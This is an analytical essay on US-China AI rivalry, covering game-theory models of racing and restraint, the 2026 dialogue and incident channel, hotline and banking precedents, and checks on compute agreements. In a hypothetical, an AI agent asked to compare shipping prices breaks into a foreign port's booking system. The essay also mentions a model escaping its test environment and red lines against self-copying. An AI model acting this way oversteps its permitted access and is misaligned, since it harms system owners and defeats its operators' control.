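Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to restrain. Racing means building and releasing AI as fast as possible. Restraining means accepting a slower pace to make AI safer. If both restrain, each gets 4 units of benefit. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2.

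Racing is then better whatever the rival does, because 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 1. Both states race and get 2, although each would get 4 if neither raced. Axios described this prisoner's dilemma among AI companies, and China-US Focus describes relations between the two governments the same way. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing in this form and reject it, arguing that it exaggerates the prize, understates the risks and ignores how one country's racing pushes the other to race.

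If either state's racing also causes an economic disaster, both states lose a further amount, d. In the table, the first number in each pair is the United States' result and the second is China's.

| Shared loss | Both restrain | Only the US races | Only China races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 4, 4 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 2, 2 |
| d = 2 | 4, 4 | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| d = 4 | 4, 4 | 1, −3 | −3, 1 | −2, −2 |

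Once d is above 1, a state that expects its rival to restrain does better by restraining too. At d = 2, for example, it gets 4 instead of 3. But if the rival races, the disaster happens anyway, and a state that held back ends up one unit worse off than if it had raced. The right choice therefore depends on p, the chance that the rival will restrain. The average results are:

Restrain: 4p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

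Race: p(5 − d) + (1 − p)(2 − d)

The expected value of restraint minus that of racing is pd − 1, so restraint is the better choice when p, the probability that the rival restrains, is greater than 1/d. At d = 2, a state needs to think its rival more likely than not to restrain. At d = 4, any probability above 25% is enough. A state that put it at 30% would then expect −0.9 from restraint and −1.1 from racing, so it would expect to lose either way but to lose less by restraining.

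The larger the loss d, the weaker the evidence a state needs about its rival before it will restrain itself. But however large d is, two states that are each sure the other will race will both race, because stopping alone would leave either one unit worse off. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only when a state is confident enough that the other side is constrained too. Even without trust, that confidence could come from inspections or from a belief that the rival fears the disaster for its own reasons.

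Economists call a game with these two stable outcomes a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch smaller prey alone. Babic and Wong (2026) say in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI competition already looks like this, partly because one country can use a model without stopping another from using it. That reason explains why both countries can gain from AI, but it doesn't show that they are in a stag hunt. In the example here, the game is a stag hunt only if the shared loss exceeds the one unit a state gains by racing alone.

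Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, find a similar dividing line in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost of a rushed AGI is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of getting AGI first, B is the value of getting it second, and x is the chance that a cautious country beats a racing one. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the threshold is 16. Both countries race if the shared cost is below 16, while above it mutual caution becomes stable as well as mutual racing.

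### Does a second racer add to the danger?

So far we have assumed that the loss is the same whether one state races or both do. That assumption fits a danger such as a self-spreading program, which a single careless laboratory could release. Other dangers grow with the number of states racing. If both states release poorly tested trading agents, for example, markets will contain twice as many of them as if only one did.

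*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds that when the danger is high and each racer adds to it, racing harms even the state that does it. The same level of danger produces a stag hunt if one racer causes all of it.

The two-state game shows the difference. If each racer causes its own loss of d, mutual racing gives each state 2 − 2d, while a state that restrains against a racing rival gets 1 − d. For any d above 1, restraint is then better whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other. In reality, the second racer probably adds some loss, but less than the first. At d = 4, mutual racing stops being stable if the second racer adds more than a quarter of the loss that the first one caused.

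*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* and the RAND game both treat racing as a single decision, but a laboratory can change its speed every month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can do this, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that the chance of a disaster rises as the most capable model moves further ahead of it. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the stag hunt, and at high risk only pacing is stable.

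Racing breaks down at high risk because a firm that stops leaves its rival in front, and the rival then has its own reason to wait for safety research to catch up. The first firm can therefore stop without relying on goodwill. A state could reason the same way about a rival that equally feared a crash, if it could see what the rival was doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

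Their formula also gives a rough threshold for "high" risk. Suppose two tied firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. Both would prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. Even then, a firm might be tempted to break away.

### When a state minds being second

In the game so far, each state cares only about its own result, but many international relations scholars doubt that states behave this way. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that governments also worry about relative gains, meaning how a deal changes their position against a rival, because a partner may later become a threat.

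To include this, let each state subtract w times its rival's result from its own. A state with w = 0 ignores the rival, and one with w = 1 cares only about the gap between them. Mutual restraint is now worth 4 − 4w, and racing alone is worth (5 − d) − w(1 − d). Restraint towards a restraining rival therefore pays only if:

d > (1 + 3w) ÷ (1 − w)

The shared loss d has to exceed 1 when w is 0, as before; about 2.3 when w is 0.25; 5 when w is 0.5; and 13 when w is 0.75. A loss of 4 is enough to persuade a state that ignores its rival's result (w = 0) to restrain itself, even if it has only modest confidence that the rival will too. The same loss cannot persuade a state with w = 0.5, even if it is certain of the rival's restraint. At a loss of 10, that state would still have to think the rival's restraint more likely than not, whereas a state with w = 0 would need to see only a 10% chance of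 it.

A state that cares only about its lead over a rival would ignore a loss that both sides share equally. If it races alone, it ends up four units ahead whether each side loses nothing or a trillion dollars. No real government is so indifferent to its own people's losses, but one that thinks mainly about the gap may not be moved by a warning that a crash would hurt everyone. It has to be told that the crash would hurt its own side more.

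*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an equally bleak result by different reasoning. In its model, players care only about their own results, but the winner takes nearly all of the prize. Each would suffer the same catastrophe whoever deployed first, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy. A greater risk therefore deters no one and only widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for the conditions in which rational players deploy despite an expected loss. This result depends on how the prize is divided. If the second country can buy or copy most of what the first one builds, as usually happens with ordinary software, being first matters far less.

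How much governments care about the gap probably varies with the subject. Neither government falls behind by helping the other's banks keep better backups, but both may care a lot about the gap in frontier models. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. He wants the United States to seek a mutual deal by threatening to slow China's progress through trade measures. The threat could make racing less attractive to China, but it could also strengthen the belief that the United States wants pacing to stay ahead.

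In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because a penalty for breaking it that looks severe today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, and a peaceful government might change its aims or lose office. Patell and Guest find that making the promise believable is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier if rivals doubt that it will, because a little reassurance may then be enough.

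Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. When there are many, a country that refuses a good deal falls behind those that accept it. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, where cooperation is hardest, because two countries are far ahead of the rest.

### How large is the shared loss?

Crossing the threshold of d = 1 requires a loss from racing that is larger than what a state would gain by racing alone while its rival holds back. If that gain is worth $500 billion, a cyberattack that costs each country $10 billion, roughly what NotPetya cost the whole world, gives a d of 0.02. A financial crisis that costs each country $2 trillion gives a d of 4.

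Those figures apply if racing makes the disaster certain. If racing adds only a 10% chance of the $2 trillion crisis, the expected loss is $200 billion and d falls to 0.4, which puts the two states back in a prisoner's dilemma. Shared economic interests are a good reason for restraint only if racing makes a very large crisis fairly likely, or if a state gains less than governments think by racing while the other holds back. For an ordinary crash or outage, shared interests are a reason to exchange warnings and prepare repairs, which require states to give up much less.

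Nobody knows the true figures, partly because, as Sullivan points out, people disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. Uncertainty alone need not prevent restraint, because in this game a state that weighs losses by their probability needs only the average loss. It would treat a 10% chance of losing 30 and a 90% chance of losing nothing the same as a certain loss of 3.

Disagreement is more damaging. If Washington puts d at 4 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, China will race, and the United States, knowing this, will race too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each government has to know that the other shares its assessment. There are some signs that this is happening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said resembled his company's. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins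 University, quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), said that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries to create political space to do more.

Losses may also fall unequally. China limits how freely money crosses its borders, so a run on Western banks might hurt it less than the United States, while a halt in world trade might hurt it more. Restraint is stable only if the expected loss is large enough to deter both countries. If governments also care about how they fare relative to their rivals, an unequal loss can even encourage recklessness. A state that cared only about its relative position would count losing 1 while its rival lost 3 as a gain of 2.

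### Playing more than once

Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can enforce restraint even without a shared loss, much as two sellers can keep prices high because each fears a price war. Suppose d is zero and both governments race permanently once either has raced. A government that cheats then gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 4 in every round. Cheating gains it nothing if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before.

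Mutual restraint lasts only if states notice cheating soon enough. If states value each round at 70% of the one before, restraint survives when cheating can go unnoticed for three rounds, but not for four.

Cooperation also depends on rivals expecting to deal with each other again. Abraham and colleagues note that the arrival of AGI could end the game, leaving the loser no way to punish the winner. In the repeated version of their game, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when the slower approach brings large benefits in the meantime. Economic agreements fit those conditions better than a pact covering the last stage of a race to AGI. Central banks expect to deal with one another for decades, and one that concealed a serious fault would soon need the others' help again.

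The model also treats each country as a single player. Sullivan notes that competing private companies drive American AI development. A president could therefore choose restraint and still need companies to comply, so p depends partly on the rival's companies.

### What rivals did in 2008

The strongest precedent for cooperation on economic stability is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lending froze across much of the world, and world trade volume fell by about 12% in 2009. The leaders of the G20 met for the first time in November 2008. At their second summit, in London in April 2009, they announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, much of it through the International Monetary Fund.

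China announced a spending plan of 4 trillion yuan (about $586 billion) just before the first summit, and the US Congress passed a $787 billion package in February 2009. At the London summit, the G20 also set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to replace a smaller forum to which mainland China did not belong. China joined the FSB, and its regulators have since helped write standards for the world's largest banks.

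One episode tested the argument about relative gains. Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary at the time, wrote in his memoir that Russian officials had suggested that Russia and China together sell their bonds in the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to force a costly rescue. Paulson wrote that China declined, while Russia denied making the proposal. China held so many of these bonds that a sudden sale would have hurt it too, so its decision is better explained by shared loss than by friendship.

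But governments in 2008 did not face the choice in the two-state game. They were already suffering the loss, so they did not have to agree on whether it was real. Their main remedy, government spending, also helped the country that used it, and nobody had to give up a lead. Chinese spending kept Chinese workers employed whether or not Congress acted. Governments were worse at keeping promises that conflicted with their national interests. In November 2008 the G20's leaders promised to raise no new trade barriers for a year, and by the following March the World Bank had found that 17 of the 20 members had taken measures that restricted trade. Still, they avoided a trade war like that of the 1930s.

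The FSB is most useful as a model for handling failures in markets. Its members agree on standards and apply them at home. It cannot compel them to do so, but banks have reason to comply because foreign lenders want to know that they are sound. The standards also allow for national differences, as when large banks from emerging economies, including China's, got extra time to meet a rule on how much loss they must be able to absorb. China and the United States could use the FSB to compare how many of their banks rely on the same AI model, and neither would fall behind by sharing this information. A laboratory asked to delay a powerful model has no similar reason to agree, because it might lose its lead.

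An earlier crisis shows what can happen when governments worry more about relative gains. In May 1931, Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, came close to collapse. France opposed a planned customs union between Austria and Germany, and would help only if Austria gave up the plan. While they argued, the panic spread to Germany and then Britain, and France later fell into a long depression. Historians disagree about how much a quick loan would have achieved, but France used the crisis to weaken a rival despite its own strong interest in a stable Europe.

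### Does trade restrain conflict?

The argument from shared loss draws on a much older idea, that countries which trade have too much to lose by fighting. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid, because modern wealth depended on credit and commerce that war would destroy. Four years later Britain and Germany, which traded heavily with each other, went to war. Angell had not called war impossible, and he was right that it would bring economic ruin, but his argument was less useful for predicting what governments would do.

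Statistical studies have reached conflicting results on whether trade reduces conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), looked at pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985 and found that those with more trade relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri, in a 1996 study of the years 1870 to 1938, found that very close economic ties made disputes more likely. The two studies cover different periods and measure dependence differently. Peace also encourages trade, which makes it difficult to tell cause from effect.

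Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile some of the evidence. He argues that leaders act on the trade they expect in future. A country that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on buying them, but may turn aggressive if it expects its suppliers to cut it off. On this view, American chip controls slow Chinese AI but also give China less to lose from a breakdown in relations.

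Countries can also use dependence as a weapon, as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). A country that controls a point through which everyone else's money, data or parts must pass can threaten to close it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes such threats by both the United States and China. Several American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, earned more in China than at home when the United States restricted sales there. China, which controls about 70% of the world's rare earths, answered with export controls of its own. Trade did not prevent these measures, though the damage each side could do may have discouraged worse ones.

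This literature is mostly about war, so it is less informative about technology races. Two countries can avoid fighting and still race, as the United States and China have done for years. The literature does suggest that policy partly determines the size of the shared loss. If a crisis in either economy would cause a loss of 1.5 units in the other, and the two countries halved their dependence on each other, that loss would fall to 0.75, below the level at which restraint can be worthwhile. Separating the two economies might make each safer from the other's mistakes but also give both countries less reason to prevent such mistakes.

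### The optimists' case

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Their argument holds in the model if the loss is large, both governments know it, and neither cares too much about the gap between them. Many optimists ask for less than mutual restraint. Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary under Biden, for example, wants to beat China on the technology while working with it on the risks (Raimondo, 2026, *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*).

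Some specialists present cooperation as a way to pursue national interests. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing on which the three American specialists discussed loss of control over AI with officials, researchers and companies. They call common cause on such risks "a strategic choice" rather than a concession. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, uses almost the same words about cooperating to keep AI from criminals and terrorists. Kyle Chan, who also contributed to it, argues for common rules because if only one country's models refuse to help with an attack, attackers will use the other's.

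Rivals can take some useful steps without a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that experts from both governments compare how they test models and limit dangerous uses, without either side promising anything in return. Each government would adopt a precaution because it worked, so it would benefit whatever its rival did and have no reason to cheat. However, governments might have taken many of these steps anyway, and they don't include a pause in development, the step most likely to give away a lead.

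Shared economic losses may not be enough to make rivals warn each other about software flaws, but expecting a warning in return can make up the difference. Suppose American officials find a flaw that could cost China 10 units, and the resulting loss of trade would cost the United States 2. If keeping the flaw secret for spying is worth 3, they will say nothing. But if they expect China to find an equally serious flaw in American systems, and the two countries exchange warnings, the United States gives up 3 and avoids losing 12, made up of 10 from the flaw in its own systems and 2 from lost trade.

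### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept all these calculations and still distrust the rival. When Bessent announced plans for talks in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Both parties had sceptics and supporters of talks, and James Lankford, a Republican, favoured a dialogue. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, doubts that sharing information and safety standards will be enough while major powers use advanced technologies against each other.

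The two camps also disagree about timing. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that, if nuclear history is a guide, serious talks about control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. A country that is behind may see any limit as a trap. A Lawfare essay agrees that a close race favours a truce, because both powers could then get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the balance between them. Bessent took the opposite view, that talks were possible because the United States was ahead.

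The nuclear record partly supports each of these views. In 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. If AI follows the same pattern, unequal rivals can agree on emergency contacts and a few narrow prohibitions, but limits on the most powerful systems will be much harder to agree on until neither side expects those limits to preserve the other's lead.

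### Would talks help a rival catch up?

The fear that talks would help a rival catch up has some basis, because safety research can also improve performance. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A country that explained a similar advance to its rival might give away months of work. In an even exchange of methods, the country that is behind usually learns more. The best Chinese open-weight model trailed by six to seven months in the cybersecurity tests, so a method that saved Chinese developers one month would remove about a seventh of the American lead there.

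Talks also give the United States information about Chinese AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see them as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Staying away would keep American methods secret, but Washington would have to guess about Chinese ones and might race to overtake a lead that doesn't exist.

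The kind of information exchanged matters most. The names of criminals who misused a model, or a warning that a common program has a flaw, would do little to help anyone train a better model. Test results reveal somewhat more, since they show what a model can do, and access to the model itself reveals a great deal. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both such access and export controls off the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment similarly rejects trading advanced chips for Chinese safety promises, but favours a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks.

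## What have governments agreed, and could they check it?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel for promptly warning each other of serious AI incidents. Both governments published those two points. Neither had publicly agreed to slow development, limit a model or admit the other's inspectors. For some other agreements reported in newspapers, the only sources are American officials.

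### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, both sides said they had exchanged views on AI's risks. The Americans added that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese added that they had objected to American restrictions on technology.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify this, but both governments published the promise, so neither could easily deny it later. Only part of what followed in 2026 was published by both governments.

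### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed to launch talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve. Bessent also announced a protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists, but the AI outcomes that the two governments published in September do not include it.

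Bessent and vice premier He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. On September 20, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

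Four days later, China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed more, saying the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster, CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), named He and Bessent as its leaders. The dialogue was the first only within the trade consultations, since officials had already met in Geneva.

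### What both governments published in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24, and the White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late the next night. According to its passage on AI, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to establish a channel for incidents.

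China published the same three points within a day, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but without the new name for AI.

The published text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. This may be partly because the negotiators ran out of time. On October 2, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster quoted a person on the Chinese side of the talks as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss the details in November.

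The same post, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), lists those details. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. That last point goes beyond the September text, which has no penalty for failing to report.

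### Did the November exchange take place?

In his New York speech on November 10, Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was evidently not yet in use. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Anadolu Agency's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). China's published summary did not mention testing. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange or said who would staff the channel.

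Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The Xinhua report mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

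It doesn't mention military AI either. Bessent's main claim about the meeting, which he made to CNBC the next day, was that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him later in the interview as saying that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. A drone that chose a single target by itself during a border clash would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

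It is unclear whether the planned November exchange took place. Yonhap had taken the date to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange was the conversation between Trump and Xi, who also had trade and Taiwan to discuss and are unlikely to have settled reporting deadlines. On November 24, five days after they met, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") (2026) still described the next round as due that month. In early December there was no public sign of a separate session. The leaders were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

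### Agreements without the two major powers

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments with authority over most frontier developers.

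Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His appeal is not binding, and a UN framework would need American and Chinese support to cover most frontier models.

### What unofficial talks can do

Much of the detailed work happens outside government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of American and Chinese experts who meet at think tanks and universities. Diplomats call this Track Two, to distinguish it from official talks. The participants can try out an idea without committing their governments, and officials can later adopt or ignore it.

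In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Another was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Negotiators defining serious loss of control could start from these two red lines, but they would still have to set a numerical threshold for "serious".

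### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company's agent, asked to compare shipping prices, breaks into the booking system of a Chinese port. The company has to notice the break-in before anyone can warn China. It then has to tell the US government, which decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. A duty officer sends the warning, and a Chinese counterpart confirms its arrival and passes it to the port. The port's engineers look for damage and, if the warning process works well, China reports back what they found.

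The longest delays may come before either government is involved. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. If the countries' roles in the port accident had been reversed, Beijing might have known about it the same day, while Washington could wait two weeks to learn of an American accident.

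In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI waited about a month after noticing the breach before telling Australia. A rule requiring the company to inform Washington at once, together with a staffed channel from Washington to Canberra, could have removed most of that delay, though neither would have helped before OpenAI noticed the breach.

The threshold for a notice has to be simple enough for a duty officer to apply at night. One workable rule would require a notice whenever an agent has entered a foreign system without permission and its operator cannot confirm that it has stopped. A broader rule, such as reporting every attempt, could make the important notices hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

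A useful notice would need to state when the incident began, which systems the agent reached and whether it was still running. The port's engineers would also want the internet addresses the agent used, so they could block them. They would learn most from a description of the flaw that let the agent in, but this is also the riskiest part to share. The same flaw might exist in software at thousands of other companies, and China's intelligence services could use it before those companies had a patch.

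### Why a government might stay silent

A government that reports an accident admits that one of its companies lost control of an agent, which invites lawsuits, embarrassment and perhaps sanctions. Suppose reporting would do the government 2 units of harm, while being caught hiding the accident would do 10. If it weighs only these harms, it will report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. If a prompt warning would also prevent 1 unit of harm from lost trade, it will report when that chance is above 10%.

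The port would probably notice a break-in eventually, so its case might well meet that threshold. An accident inside a laboratory's own network might never become known abroad, and the government there would have little reason to disclose it. Yet news that a model had escaped its test environment in one country could be the most valuable warning the other ever received.

An intelligence agency that was using the flaw, or running the agent, would argue against giving any notice, to keep its work secret. A government could also use the channel to disguise an attack, by blaming a runaway agent for damage done by its own hackers. That lie would be harder to sustain if the notice included details that the victim could check against its own records.

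A government that doesn't report an incident can also put itself at risk. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A country that believes a rival has attacked its ports may retaliate. Both governments therefore have a reason to report incidents that the other is likely to see anyway.

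### Lessons from hotlines

Some people compare the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for a faster link, because the leaders' messages took hours to arrive. The hotline opened in 1963 and carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour.

The hotline worked well for explaining actions the other side could already see. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have wondered whether the Americans were joining the war in the Middle East.

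Governments have been much less willing to report accidents they hope to keep secret. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. That September, countries adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. A runaway AI agent leaves no radioactive fallout for other countries to detect, so a government may have a better chance of hiding it.

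A line is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At other times, China has suspended military contacts to show displeasure. An AI channel would be more reliable if technicians used it every week for minor matters, because routine use would make it easier for both governments to keep it open during a dispute.

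### Lessons from bank supervisors

Banking regulators have already answered the questions that the negotiators left for November. In the European Union, a financial firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying a computer incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it. It must then send an update within 72 hours and a final report within a month. One of the thresholds for classifying an incident as major is a cost of more than €100,000. American banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious incident. In 2025 the FSB, whose members include the United States and China, published a common format so that authorities in different countries could compare such reports.

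Reporting in stages would suit AI incidents. A government could report the time and the affected system at once and the cause later, so it would not have to choose between staying silent and making a confident statement that might be wrong.

The main difference is that a supervisor can examine a bank's records and fine it for a late report, while neither China nor the United States can do this to the other. The banking model therefore offers both countries a good reporting form and timetable, but no way to make a reluctant government use them.

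### Direct contact between laboratories

American officials have reportedly considered having the laboratories share incident information themselves. Their engineers would understand a notice immediately, and a company could warn another without its government having to admit anything. Banks and other financial firms already do this through FS-ISAC, an American-based industry group that since 1999 has let them exchange warnings about attacks, anonymously if they wish.

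The same approach would be harder between American and Chinese companies. A Chinese laboratory would probably want its government's permission before describing an accident to an American competitor. An American company would have to make sure its message did not break export rules. Companies also have commercial reasons to stay quiet, particularly those that have just sold shares to the public. A warning that went only to other AI companies would not help the port in the example, so the laboratories' exchange could add to an official channel but not replace it. ABC News reports that OpenAI has called for secure lines that also include the operators of critical infrastructure.

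### Could they ban AI-driven worms?

Fei's proposal to limit AI-driven worms is narrower than most AI arms control proposals, and it protects both economies. In its simplest version, both governments would promise not to release an AI program that spreads by itself. After NotPetya, both have good reason to fear that such a program would spread back to the country that released it.

Governments could mostly check the promise only after someone broke it. Researchers can capture and study copies of a worm, but establishing who sent it takes longer. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack. Criminals could also release a worm from either country, so the promise would work better if each government agreed to help shut down worms running on computers in its territory.

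In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The precedent is mixed, because security firms then saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies, but US officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The Americans could judge compliance only from the attacks they detected, and the same would be true of an agreement on worms.

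### What inspectors could see in a data centre

The agreements of 2026 require little checking because they limit little. A deal to pace frontier development would require much more checking, and large data centres are the easiest place to start. A site with 100,000 AI chips might draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines, so a government would struggle to hide the site.

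A photograph doesn't show who is using the chips. Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries, and on November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on both these rentals and chip sales. Counting the chips in China would therefore miss some of the computing power that Chinese laboratories could use.

Nor does it show what the chips are computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the laboratory would have to show how it had trained each model they found. If a share f of the chips had worked on a forbidden model, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of k chips would be:

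1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the chips had done forbidden work, inspectors who sampled 300 chips would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. The same sample size works whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million. But the inspectors need a list of every chip, so someone must track chips from the factory, which smuggling has already made difficult.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still detect cheating. Many of these technologies did not exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them, so the paper presents the system as something states could eventually build.

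### Checking tests and incident reports

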